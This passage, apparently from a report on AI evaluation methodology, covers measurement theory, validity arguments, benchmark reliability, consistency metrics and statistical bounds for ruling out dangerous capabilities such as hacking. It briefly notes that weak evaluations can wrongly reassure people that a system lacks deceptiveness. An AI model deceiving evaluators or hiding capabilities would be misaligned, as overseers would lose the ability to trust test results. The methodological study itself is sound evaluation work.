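| Errors average out | Repeated tests of one system under the same conditions | It hides a constant error, upwards or downwards |
| Ability has one dimension | Sorting strong systems from weak ones | It overstates a system's weakest skills and understates its strongest |
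| Items are independent | Estimating an average | It usually makes the margin of error too small |
| One phrasing per question is enough | Users who word their requests as the test does | It raises some systems' scores and lowers others' |
| The prompt and computing budget are fixed | Noticing changes between versions | It understates what a determined user could get from the system |

Jo and Wilson think that classical test theory's assumptions about error are reasonable for people but not for AI systems, whose results shift systematically with wording, settings and context. They therefore add terms to the theory:

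φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + εᵢ

Here φᵢ is the observed result on question i and θᵢ is the system's underlying success rate on it. The functions s, r and g are the shifts due to the wording and structure of the question (xᵢ), settings such as how random the output is (h), and context such as the system prompt (c). The last term, εᵢ, is random error, the only term that more data will reliably remove. A score of 60% has a standard error of about 2.4 points on a test of 400 questions and 0.5 points on a test of 10,000. If an unsuitable prompt lowers the system's score by five points, both results will be about five points too low, but the larger test's result will look more trustworthy because its standard error is smaller.

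Assuming a single dimension may also hide what an ability score measures. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted several statistical models to results from a public leaderboard of language models. The standard method from psychology produced one dominant factor, which looked like general ability but seemed to be mostly a proxy for the size of the system. Kearns then built a model in which size influences several separate capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. It predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than a model based on scaling laws, which relate a system's performance to its size. If "ability" largely means size, the score might still be good enough for sorting systems roughly, but it would help little in choosing between two systems of the same size.

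A model that wrongly assumes tasks are independent can overestimate or underestimate success, depending on the question. Suppose a system succeeds half the time on each of two tasks. If the results are independent, it completes both with probability 25% and at least one with probability 75%. If it always passes both or fails both, each probability is 50%. In that case, assuming independence would make the system look less capable to a buyer who needs both tasks done, and more dangerous to a regulator who fears that either of two attacks might work.

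Dependence also widens the margin of error. An evaluator who asks 100 questions in 20 wordings each has 2,000 answers. But if answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 answers give only as much information about the average as 190 independent ones, and the real standard error is more than three times the one calculated by assuming independence. Jo and Wilson account for this by resampling whole questions, with all their wordings, when they estimate uncertainty.

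Testing with a fixed prompt and budget usually underestimates what a system could do, as the one-attempt test of security tasks did. But it can overestimate what the system will do for a buyer whose staff write worse prompts than the evaluators did.

### Five theories of capability

Evaluators can replace some of these assumptions, but only by making others. Jo and Wilson describe five theories of capability, all originally devised for people, and argue that none is strictly better than the rest. Two of the five are classical test theory and item response theory, which the first section introduced.

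Cognitive diagnostic models describe ability as a set of skills, each of which the test-taker has or hasn't mastered, and require a list of the skills each question needs. For example, 3 + 4 − 1 needs addition and subtraction. Someone with the right skills answers correctly unless they slip, and someone without them can still guess correctly. In one version a question requires all its listed skills, while in another any one of them is enough.

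Bayesian network skill models add links between skills, so that mastery of one can depend on mastery of another. Evidence about one skill also changes the estimates of those connected to it. Intelligent tutoring systems use such models to track what a student knows.

Response time models also consider how long an answer takes, because a person's speed is a sign of fluency or effort. But an AI system's speed may depend mainly on its hardware and on how busy the servers are. Jo and Wilson suggest instead measuring the computation that a system chooses to use, such as the number of tokens it generates while reasoning, and adding a separate term for the effects of hardware and settings.

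The two skill-based theories need someone to decide in advance which skills exist and which questions use them. That decision is itself an idealisation, and the experiment below shows how much can depend on it.

### Why one phrasing isn't enough

Jo and Wilson test only one of the systematic shifts, the effect of wording, so their working formula for classical test theory is

φ = θ + s(x) + ε

Suppose a system answers the published wording of a question correctly 70% of the time. Its underlying success rate θ might be 70%, or it might be 80% with a wording that lowers the score by ten points, or 60% with one that raises it by ten. Asking the same question a thousand more times would average out the random error ε but leave all three possibilities open. Statisticians call θ unidentified, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind couldn't determine it.

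The same few people usually write a whole benchmark, often from a template, so one habit of phrasing can shift the scores on every question in the same direction. Adding more questions may therefore not correct the overall average. It would if the wordings varied independently, because the shifts would tend to cancel.

Jo and Wilson's solution is to define θ as the average success rate over all the natural ways of wording a question, so the shifts average zero by definition. An evaluator can then estimate θ by writing several versions of each question and averaging the results. Nobody knows the full range of natural wordings, so some bias remains. Jo and Wilson claim that this bias shrinks if the new versions resemble natural wordings more closely than the original did, but a closer resemblance only lowers the limit on how large the bias can be. An unrepresentative wording may happen to have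 no bias.

The definition also makes θ depend on whose wordings count as natural. A company automating replies to customers should care about how its customers write, which may be very different from how exam questions are written. The same system could therefore have different correct values of θ for two buyers.

### What the experiment found

Jo and Wilson tested seven open systems from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with one to seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They used four tasks from LMEntry, a benchmark of elementary word tasks such as deciding which of two words has more letters, and four from BIG-Bench Hard, which has harder tasks such as recognising sarcasm or judging whether an argument is valid. For each question, they used 20 of about 150 available variations in wording and format, and compared the results with 20 answers to the original version.

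On some tasks, the original wording moved a system's average score by as much as 15 percentage points, and the direction varied between systems. In a task about rhymes, the original wording lowered the score of one Llama system and raised the scores of a Qwen and a Gemma system, so no single correction would work for all of them. The wording also affected rankings. In the original version of a task on judging causes, the largest Qwen system scored below the middle one, and the larger Gemma system scored below the smaller. With 20 wordings, the larger system scored higher in both pairs, as one would expect.

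Jo and Wilson also report a second measure, the typical distance between the result for one wording and the average for that question. It ranged from 10 to 50 points. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they seem to have drawn one answer per wording, and each answer is either right or wrong. A system unaffected by wording, with a 50% chance of answering correctly each time, would score 50 points on this measure. The shifts in average scores are more convincing because random variation largely cancels out over hundreds of questions.

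They then analysed the answers under four of the theories, leaving out response times. The average and item response theory mostly ranked the systems in the same order, as they did in Li and colleagues' much larger sample. Item response theory separated some systems that the average could not, and needed fewer questions to do it. But equal accuracy didn't always mean equal ability. One Qwen system was equally accurate at recognising sarcasm and at deciding whether words belonged to a category, yet its estimated ability was lower for sarcasm, because the category questions were harder. (Difficulty here depends on how these seven systems performed, so the estimates might change with a different group.)

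The two skill-based theories, a cognitive diagnostic model and a Bayesian network, gave similar estimates for most skills but very different ones for social reasoning. The systems did badly at recommending films, a task that requires social reasoning according to the assumed map. The cognitive diagnostic model could explain these failures only by lowering its estimate of that skill. The Bayesian network included an extra skill, world knowledge, and could attribute many of the failures to a lack of it, so its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher for the same answers. A firm choosing a system to handle complaints might accept a candidate under one analysis and reject it under the other, and the data don't show which skill was missing.

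The study's main weakness is that all seven systems were small and far less capable than others now in wide use. Jo and Wilson also tried GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on two sets of questions, with five rewordings each. The shifts were mostly smaller, from zero to about eight points on film recommendations and somewhat more on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They did not test systems that reason at length before answering, or methods that pick the best of several attempts. They also chose the skill map themselves, as a demonstration. The experiment shows that an evaluator's assumptions can change conclusions, but it is a poor guide to how large the effect would be for the best current systems.

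### A test for harm

An evaluator can check whether an idealisation does harm by asking whether relaxing it would change the answer to the question at hand. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes a common view that an idealisation is harmless if correcting it would barely change the model's predictions. An evaluator can be more lenient, because predictions may change a good deal without altering a decision.

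Take the assumption that one phrasing is enough, and suppose that wording can shift any system's score by up to eight points either way. When someone compares two results, A and B, the wording affects the difference between them as follows, leaving out random error:

φ_A − φ_B = (θ_A − θ_B) + (s_A − s_B)

An engineer who compares tonight's version of a system with last night's, using the same wordings, can expect s_A and s_B to be nearly equal and cancel out, so the assumption does no harm unless the update changed how the system reacts to wording. A buyer comparing systems from two companies can't count on this, as the rhyming task showed. In the worst case the shifts differ by 16 points, which is enough to reverse a lead of five points but not one of 20. If a buyer needs a system that succeeds at least 70% of the time, a score of 74% doesn't settle the matter, because the underlying rate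 could be anywhere from 66% to 82%. That buyer should test the system with more wordings before deciding.

Relaxing an assumption can even reverse a conclusion. Levins gives the example of a standard equation for population growth:

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

Here x is the size of the population, r its growth rate and K the number the environment can support. Biologists had concluded from this equation that faster-growing species have smaller populations on average, because a high r also makes the population crash faster when K falls. But if K is fixed and predators remove a constant fraction p of the population, the population settles at K(1 − p/r), which increases with r. If p is 0.1, doubling r from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the population from half of K to three quarters. Levins calls the original result fragile and refuses to assert it as a biological fact.

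To guard against such results, Levins recommended studying a problem with several models that simplify it differently, and trusting what they agree on: "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". This works only if the simplifications are independent. Average scores and item response theory, for example, often give similar rankings, but if both use answers to the same wording of each question, comparing their rankings can't reveal a bias from that wording.

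Luo and Chua (2026) distinguish three ways to check an idealisation: within a model, between models and by measurement. For a capability model, an evaluator could do the first by relaxing one assumption and keeping the rest, the second by analysing the same answers under a different theory, and the third by measuring the neglected effect directly. Measurement often takes the least work. For example, rewording 50 questions from a benchmark of 5,000 would give a rough idea of whether wording matters enough to justify rewording the others.

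All three checks fail for some assumptions. According to some philosophers, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, certain distortions can't be removed without dismantling the whole model. In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) similarly criticizes a proposal for AI systems that learn on their own. One theory behind the proposal defines learning as continuously correcting errors through feedback from the environment, but the proposal's planned tests measure performance on fixed tasks. Kalaitzidis argues that these tests can't count as a simplification of such learning, because they leave out the feedback that defines it. The objection is strongest when the question is how a system learns. A buyer who only wants to know whether a system will improve during its first month of use could find out by running it for a month.

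## How does the purpose of an evaluation limit what it may claim?

The same score may justify one claim but not another, because a simplification can suit one question and distort the answer to another. Designers of school and university exams have worked on this problem for decades under the name of validity, which is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score.

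### Validity belongs to a use of a score

The American Educational Research Association and two other organisations publish the main professional guidance on testing in the United States, *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014). It says that speaking of "the validity of the test" is a mistake, because only an interpretation of the scores for a particular use can be valid.

Suppose a school uses a mathematics test to decide which students may take an advanced course. It needs evidence that students with high scores do better in the course than those with low scores. If the school later uses the same scores to judge its teachers, this evidence doesn't support the new use, because some teachers may have started with weaker students. AERA makes whoever proposes a new use responsible for providing evidence for it. By this rule, a regulator who reuses an engineer's nightly test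 results has to show that they suit the regulator's question.

In 1975, Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, distinguished the question of whether a test is a good measure of what it is supposed to measure from the question of whether anyone should use it for the proposed purpose. A good answer to the first doesn't settle the second, which depends on the consequences of using the test. Psychologists call what a test is supposed to measure a construct, and Messick described two ways a test can fail to measure it. The test can leave out part of the construct, as when an anxiety test covers only physical symptoms, or something irrelevant can affect the scores, as when a mathematics test uses words that students still learning English don't know. Both faults reduce construct validity, which is the degree to which a score is evidence about the construct.

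Some specialists object to using "validity" this way. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that the word has come to cover two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether a use of it is justified. Others treat validity as a property of the test itself, and call a test valid if the construct it is meant to measure causes differences in the scores. Neither view lets anyone treat evidence for one use of a test as evidence for another. Cizek would have users justify the meaning and the use separately, and a test that is valid in the causal sense could still be a poor basis for a particular decision.

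### From a score to a decision

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that experts gave plenty of advice on how to collect evidence of validity but little on which evidence to collect. Kane proposed writing out the argument that leads from a score to a conclusion, then looking for evidence for each step. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to the method, lists four steps: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications.

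In an invented example, an online shop wants a system to answer customers' emails without supervision. It tries the system on 400 old emails, and staff judge 360 of the answers acceptable, a score of 90%.

| Step | What the shop has to claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The marks reflect the quality of the answers | Clear marking rules, and agreement between markers |
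| Generalisation | The system would average about 90% on all emails of this kind | A large random sample that the system has not seen before |
| Extrapolation | It would do about as well on the emails that customers will send | A trial on current emails |
| Implications | The shop should let it answer without supervision | The costs of mistakes and of the alternatives, and the effects on different customers |

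If the test used 400 randomly chosen emails, the system's average on emails of this kind is probably between 87% and 93%. But suppose the emails date from spring and the shop plans to start using the system in December, when most customers write about late parcels. A trial on December emails gives a score of 80%. Suppose also that a bad answer costs the shop $20 on average, and paying someone to write a good one costs $3. At 90%, mistakes cost $2 per email, so the system is worth using, but at 80% they cost $4, so it isn't. The shop would break even at 85%, which is below the whole range from the first test. Testing more spring emails would have narrowed that range and made the wrong decision look safer.

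Good evidence for one step can't make up for missing evidence at another. Kane compared the steps to the spans of a bridge, all of which have to hold. The practical guide advises evaluators to concentrate on the most questionable assumption. In many AI evaluations, that assumption probably concerns extrapolation, because adding questions to a benchmark is easier than observing a system at work.

An evaluator only needs to go as far along the chain as the purpose requires. An engineer who wants to know whether tonight's version is worse than last night's on the same kind of task can stop at generalisation. To claim that the new version will annoy customers, the engineer would also need the third step.

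### Conditions for inferences from benchmarks

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapted Kane's approach to benchmarks for machine learning. They describe five inferences and give conditions that would justify each:

| Inference | From | To | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | A score on the test questions | The expected score on new questions from the same source | The questions are independent of the system, come independently from one source, and are numerous enough |
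| Extrapolation | The expected score on one benchmark | Scores on other relevant benchmarks | Results hold up across related problems and data, and scores under one measure are informative about others |
| Conceptualisation | Scores across benchmarks | Performance on the task in general | The benchmark problem captures the task, the data represent its categories, and the measure reflects success |
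| Predictability | The best score so far | The best possible score | Developers have tried diverse methods with enough data, and the data include the relevant information |
| Decision | Performance on the task | An action | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits, treats groups fairly, and has no harmful wider effects |

These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so weaker ones can be enough for a modest claim. Freiesleben and Zezulka also note that broader claims need stronger conditions and therefore more evidence. They recommend narrowing the claim when the evidence falls short.

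One example is ImageNet, a benchmark in which systems sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Between 2010 and 2015, the lowest error rate fell from 28.2% to 3.57%, and many researchers took this as a measure of progress in image classification generally. But when other researchers collected new photographs by the same procedure, systems did about 11% to 14% worse on them. The benchmark also let a system make five guesses per photograph and passed it if one matched the official label, even though about a fifth of the photographs had several plausible labels. An error rate of 3.57% is therefore weak evidence of how often a system would misclassify other photographs.

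The ranking of systems was much more stable. Systems that did better on ImageNet also tended to do better on the new photographs and on other collections. Researchers could use ImageNet to claim that newer systems were better than older ones, but not to claim that a system would make errors about 4% of the time in practice. A ranking is enough for a buyer choosing among several systems, but someone deciding whether any of them is good enough to use needs to know how often it will be wrong in practice.

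Claims about language models are often more ambitious because they concern general abilities such as reasoning. For these claims, Freiesleben and Zezulka would also require a theory of the ability, including how it relates to other abilities, and test questions that cover the behaviour the theory predicts. They point out that decades of research on human thinking have shown how hard this is, and that nobody knows how well theories of human thinking apply to language models.

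### How often benchmark designers supply the evidence

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences and searched the titles and abstracts for relevant terms, which left 2,189. A language model screened these down to 522, and 29 experts then read them and kept 445. Their main findings were:

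| Practice | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Contested ideas, such as "harmlessness", were the subject of 47.8% of the definitions. In Kane's terms, few articles did the statistical work that generalisation needs, and fewer than a third made the comparison that would most directly support extrapolation. Not all of these are faults. A benchmark that engineers use only to compare versions of a system may not need a realistic setting, but its designers should then avoid claims about how systems will perform at work.

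The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the articles, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also covers only articles up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference.

Bean and colleagues use two mathematics tests to show how a claim can go beyond its evidence. They consider GSM8K, a set of school word problems, a generally valid measure of performance on such problems, but want more explanation of how those problems relate to "logical reasoning" in general. The AIME competition doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a system can solve similar problems with awkward numbers.

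Kearns tried to measure construct validity directly, using results from 4,395 systems on 19 groups of questions. The dominant factor described earlier, apparently a proxy for size, accounted for 72% of the variation the groups shared. To test the alternative model, which separates size from capability, Kearns left out each group in turn, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and used those estimates to predict how the highest-scoring fifth of systems would do on the missing group.

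The new model had a lower average squared error than the one based on scaling laws (1.16 against 1.47). But it did better on only 12 of the 19 groups, and about 70% of its advantage came from one group, a set of puzzles about the timing of events. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.637), so the result is weak evidence that the new model predicts better. All the groups came from one collection of rather artificial questions, so even a clear win would not have shown that the estimated capabilities predict performance in real work.

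### Best-case and dependable performance

Even a correct average can support very different claims. Suppose a system succeeds in 90% of independent tries. In ten tries, it is almost certain to succeed at least once (1 − 0.1¹⁰), but it has only about a 35% chance of succeeding every time (0.9¹⁰). To have a 90% chance of ten successes in a row, it would need a success rate of about 99% per try.

The first figure measures the system's best case. It suits someone who can try repeatedly and recognise a success, such as a mathematician with a program that checks proofs, or the criminal in the hospital example. The second measures how dependable the system is, which matters to the shop because its customers would receive every answer. Researchers call these measures pass@k and pass^k respectively, where k is the number of tries.

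Both calculations assume that the tries are independent. But a system could also average 90% by always succeeding on nine tasks out of ten and always failing on the tenth:

| How the system averages 90% | At least one success in ten tries at a task | Ten successes in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Each try is independent | Over 99.99% | 35% |
| It always succeeds on 90% of tasks and never on the rest | 90% | 90% |

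The average score can't distinguish these two systems. An evaluator has to repeat the same tasks to find out which kind it is.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested how consistently AI systems answer simple questions, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 groups of four questions, each with an original and three variants that changed details such as names or layout. They put every question to 18 systems six times, and used the results to estimate how often a system would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. The five best systems answered 96% to 98% of single tries correctly. When all 16 answers had to be right, their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 86%. When at least one of the 16 had to be right, all five scored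 100%.

A small gap in single-try scores can become a large gap in dependability. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% on single tries, 6.6 points behind the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra. Under the consistency requirement it scored 63.0%, 29.4 points behind. Part of this larger gap depends on how blocked answers are scored. Safety filters blocked Claude Opus 5.5's answers in 1.6% of tries, and Kelly and colleagues counted these as failures. Counting them as correct would raise its score under that requirement to 67.4%. Their choice suits a buyer who needs an answer every time, but a researcher who wants to know how often the system gives wrong answers should count blocked answers separately.

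The results also show that a system's repeated tries at the same question are far from independent. GPT-6.2 Astra was correct on 97.8% of single tries. If its tries had been independent, it would have given 16 correct answers in a row only 70% of the time, but the study estimated 92.4%. The system usually answered a repeated question either correctly every time or wrongly every time. Failures on different variants of a question were much less related. For the 12 best systems, the consistency score was only two to eight points higher than it would have been if results on the four questions in a group were independent. For systems like these, rewording a question is a better test of dependability than repeating it.

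Kelly and colleagues deliberately kept only questions that at least one AI system had got wrong during development of the test, which probably makes the questions harder for AI systems than others that people find equally easy. The 86% figure is therefore not an estimate of how dependable the systems are on simple questions in general. The study also doesn't show that people are more dependable. Individual people were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions that remained in the test, but nobody asked them the same question repeatedly.

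### Ruling out a danger

Evaluators who want to rule out a danger need a claim about what a system can't do, which is harder to support than either of these. Suppose they give a system one try at each of 60 hacking tasks, chosen at random from some large collection, and it fails them all. Its true success rate p on such tasks might still be above zero. The largest rate that is reasonably compatible with 60 failures is the one that would produce them only 5% of the time:

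(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.049

The evaluators can therefore be 95% confident that the system would succeed in less than about 5% of tries at tasks like these. (When every try fails, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tries.) Perfect scores carry a similar uncertainty. The best systems in the study by Kelly and colleagues scored 100% for at least one correct answer per group, but the 95% interval extends down to 97.3%.

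The evaluators might instead have given the system ten tries at each of six tasks. If it tends to repeat its failures, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, they learn little more from the 60 tries than they would from six. With six independent failures, the upper bound on its success rate is 39%.

Whether 5% is reassuring depends on the purpose. A buyer who wants to test the security of its own network can conclude that the system would be useless. But as the hospital example showed, even a 2% rate is enough for a criminal who can make 200 independent attempts. To be 95% confident that 200 attempts would have less than a 5% chance of producing any success, the evaluators would need about 11,700 failures in a row.

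All these bounds apply only to tasks like those in the test, with the same prompts and settings. The 60 failures give no statistical bound for other tasks or better prompting. Settings can greatly affect scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5's consistency score rose from 35.3% to 67.6% when Kelly and colleagues had it reason more before answering. Bean and colleagues also describe an evaluation in which the highest scores came from answers the systems were unlikely to produce, so the systems could do the tasks but usually didn't.

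Messick gave the example of a spelling test in which a teacher reads words aloud. If a student writes nothing, the teacher can report that the student failed to spell the words, but must rule out other explanations, such as deafness, inattention or lack of interest, before reporting that the student can't spell. Burden warns that poor evaluations can likewise make people overconfident that a system lacks a trait, such as deceptiveness.

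Evaluators can strengthen the case by excluding other explanations for the failures. Freiesleben and Zezulka give an example from sociology, the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used survey data to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score was 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. The evidence supports the conclusion that predictions from the data usually available are likely to be poor, but not that such outcomes are impossible to predict. The teams tried a wide range of methods, so the choice of method is less likely to explain the low scores, but they had data on only 4,242 families, with nearly 13,000 facts about each. When researchers later interviewed 40 of the children and their families, they found influences that the survey had missed, such as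 one girl's strong support from people outside her immediate family.

In the hacking case, evaluators could employ several independent teams, let them use different methods, and give the system the tools and time a real criminal would have. If all the teams fail, the evaluators can say that attackers with those skills and resources probably couldn't get the system to do the tasks. That may be enough for a regulator that has good reason to think criminals are no better equipped.

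### Why failing to rule out a danger does not show it

People can also make the opposite mistake and treat a danger that nobody has ruled out as one that somebody has found. The upper bound of 5% doesn't mean that the system has a 5% success rate, or that there is a 5% chance that it is dangerous. The bound depends partly on how much testing the evaluators did:

| Tries, all failures | Upper bound on the success rate (95% confidence) |
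|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

All three rows could describe the same system, and that system might be unable to do any of the tasks. Anyone who read the bound as an estimate of danger would conclude that the least-tested system is the most dangerous.

Evaluators need only one success to show that a system can do something dangerous, as long as they check that the success was genuine. If the system succeeds at one of the 60 hacking tasks, the upper bound rises only from about 5% to about 8%, but the evaluators can now say that it can do that task. A claim about danger still needs the other steps in Kane's chain. Correct answers to examination questions about viruses don't show that a system could guide someone through the laboratory work. Whether such an ability would lead to actual harm is a separate question, which a later section discusses.

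Developers and regulators often have to act before anyone has shown a danger or ruled it out. For example, a developer might reasonably add safeguards after an inconclusive test if the safeguards have few drawbacks and the possible harm is severe. The developer can defend this precaution without claiming that the system is dangerous. If the safeguards would stop hospitals from using the system to find weaknesses in their own networks, the developer has more reason to run further tests first.

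## When can a model built for one question answer another?

Under the American testing standards, anyone who proposes a new use for a test has to provide evidence for it. They rarely have to start from nothing, because some of the original evidence usually still applies. Evaluations are also expensive, and a small firm may have no realistic alternative to using somebody else's results. But it is difficult to work out which parts of the original evidence apply to the new use.

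### Three kinds of reuse

People may apply a capability model to new tasks, use it for a new decision, or use published results they had no part in producing. In Parker's scheme, a model has to suit a target, a user, a method, the circumstances and a goal, and each kind of reuse changes a different one of the five.

| Kind of reuse | What changes | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks | The target, and often the circumstances | Whether the system succeeds as often on each type of task, and how common each type is |
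| A new decision | The goal | How accurate the estimate has to be, what mistakes cost, and whether the decision will change the thing measured |
| Published results in new hands | The user, and usually the goal | How the producers got the results, and what they left out or averaged together |

Many cases combine all three, as when the regulator used the engineer's results in the hospital example. In such cases, a model's past successes may not be especially relevant, as Parker warns in *Model Evaluation*.

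### Why a new purpose needs a new justification

A simulation that explains past events well may still forecast badly. Modellers usually adjust a simulation until it reproduces the events they want to explain, and they may fit it to chance details that won't recur. To show that it can forecast, they would have to test it several times on data they had never seen. Explaining events doesn't require such a test, so evidence that a simulation explains them well isn't enough to show that it can forecast.

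Readers often use a model to answer a new question without checking whether it can. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book written for the Club of Rome, used a simple computer model to illustrate how delayed feedback could make the world's population collapse. The book warned that its graphs were not exact predictions, but also said the model was developed enough to be of some use to decision-makers. Many people read the graphs as forecasts, and critics attacked them as such.

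Some modellers in southern France handled a similar request better. They had built a simulation for role-playing games in which farmers in the Cévennes explored how pine trees were spreading into their pastures. When the farmers asked to use it to plan what to do about the trees, the modellers built a new version with finer spatial detail instead of handing over the game.

Reuse is safest when the new question is an easier version of the old one, and the new justification can then sometimes be very short. A capability model that can estimate a success rate to within five points can also estimate it to within ten, as long as the users, tasks and method stay the same. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data Models, Representation, and Adequacy-for-Purpose*, give the example of a rain gauge that shows 35 mm after wind has blown some of the rain past it. The reading is too low to be a good measurement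 of the rainfall, but it is good enough to show that more than 10 mm fell.

Extending a model to a new question is riskier when nobody knows why it worked for the original one. Jacquart (2016), in *Similarity, Adequacy, and Purpose*, considers how far scientists can extend a successful model, with examples from astrophysics, where researchers draw conclusions about the whole universe from the small part they can observe. Jacquart distinguishes whether a model resembles its target from whether it is adequate for answering a question. The choices modellers make while building a model affect whether it will work for a new purpose or in a new domain, and Jacquart argues that extending it depends on its resemblance to the target.

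A model's adequacy for one question isn't enough to show that it can answer another. Suppose a benchmark's tasks are easier than a firm's real work, which raises the score by ten points, but the tester writes worse prompts than the firm does, which lowers it by ten. The two errors cancel, so the score correctly predicts the firm's success rate. If a second firm does the same work but its prompts are as bad as the tester's, the score will be ten points too high for that firm, even though it has always been accurate for the first.

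### Carrying a result over to new tasks

*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) sets out conditions under which researchers can use an experimental result from one population to estimate the effect in another. For example, a trial in Los Angeles might measure a treatment's effect in each age group, while New York's population is older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, researchers can estimate the overall effect in New York by averaging the Los Angeles results, weighting each age group by its share of New York's population.

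An evaluator can do the same with tasks, by treating "give the task to the system" as the treatment:

P*(success) = Σ P(success | z) P*(z)

Here z is a type of task, and the star marks the new setting. P(success | z) is the success rate on that type of task in the original setting, P*(z) is that type's share of tasks in the new setting, and Σ means summing over all types. The formula is valid only if the success rate for each type is the same in both settings. Apart from the mix of task types, no difference between the settings should affect the chance of success.

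Suppose Firm A tests a system on software bug reports. The system fixes 80% of the bugs in well-specified reports and 30% of those in messy reports, which leave out important details. Well-specified reports make up 70% of the total at Firm A but only 20% at Firm B.

Firm A: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65

Firm B: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.40

If B had copied A's overall figure of 65%, its estimate would have been 25 points too optimistic. The formula corrects for this if the 80% and the 30% also hold at B.

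Now suppose that they don't. At A, half the messy reports leave out details that someone has recorded elsewhere in the company's files. The system can look up these details, and it fixes 50% of the bugs in those reports. It fixes only 10% of the bugs in the other half, where no record exists, so its average on messy reports is 30%. Nobody at B keeps such records, so the system fixes 10% of the bugs in B's messy reports. Its overall success rate there is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 24%. The estimate of 40% was much too high, even though A measured its success rates correctly and B counted its messy reports correctly.

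Adjusting for the mix of tasks can make an estimate worse. If B's reports are just like A's but B's staff are quicker to call a report messy, the right estimate is A's unadjusted overall figure, 65%.

| Why B classes 80% of its reports as messy | B's true success rate |
|---|---|
| It gets more reports like A's messy ones | 40% |
| Its reports are like A's, but its staff use a stricter standard | 65% |
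| It gets more messy reports, and has no records to fill the gaps | 24% |

Pearl and Bareinboim describe the same problem in their two cities. Suppose the researchers in Los Angeles recorded language skill instead of age, and that language skill has no influence on the treatment but is correlated with age. If New Yorkers acquire the skill at a younger age, and the two cities have the same mix of ages, the researchers should apply the overall result to New York unchanged. If New Yorkers differ in age, the researchers may need to adjust it. Both explanations fit the language data equally well, so the researchers have to know why the two populations differ.

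"Messy" is a similar stand-in for whether the system can find the missing details, which is what matters at A and B. With three types of report (well specified, messy with records, and messy without records), the formula gives the correct 24% for B. An evaluator therefore has to choose types that capture the causes of success. Dividing tasks by department or programming language may be easier, but it helps only if it separates tasks that are hard for the system for different reasons.

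To make such assumptions visible, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of causes and mark every variable that may arise differently in the two settings. Leaving a variable unmarked means claiming that it arises the same way in both. If a researcher has to mark every variable, they can learn nothing about the second setting from an experiment in the first. Researchers seldom state their assumptions this clearly. According to Pearl and Bareinboim, they prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because an explicit assumption invites criticism. For example, an evaluation may warn only that "results may not generalise". Readers can't do much with that warning, but they could check a statement that the success rate on messy reports depends on access to old records.

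Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, distinguishes three levels at which two populations can differ:

- The mix can differ. If smaller classes help pupils more when their teachers are good, the benefit will be smaller in a district with fewer good teachers.
- The strength or direction of an influence can differ. Extra lessons may help pupils in one district and harm them in another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs them.
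- The mechanism can differ. A cause that operates in one population may have no path to the outcome in the other.

Adjusting the weights corrects only for differences in the mix of reports. It doesn't account for the missing records at B, which changed how much a messy report lowered the system's chances of success. If B's security rules had also kept the system from opening the code, it would have fixed nothing, and no choice of weights would have predicted that.

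### The extrapolator's circle

B could find out whether A's success rates apply by testing the system thoroughly on its own reports, but then it would no longer need A's results. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. To know that two settings are similar enough, researchers may already need to know what they hoped to learn by extrapolating. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews Steel's book on the subject, which takes most of its examples from biology and social science.

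One response is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. Trott objects that this makes reuse easiest to justify when people know least, since someone who has never looked at B's reports has no specific reason for doubt. The philosopher Francesco Guala treats the claim that a result carries over as a hypothesis to test. That is sensible when a test is possible, but researchers often study a substitute because they can't test the real target.

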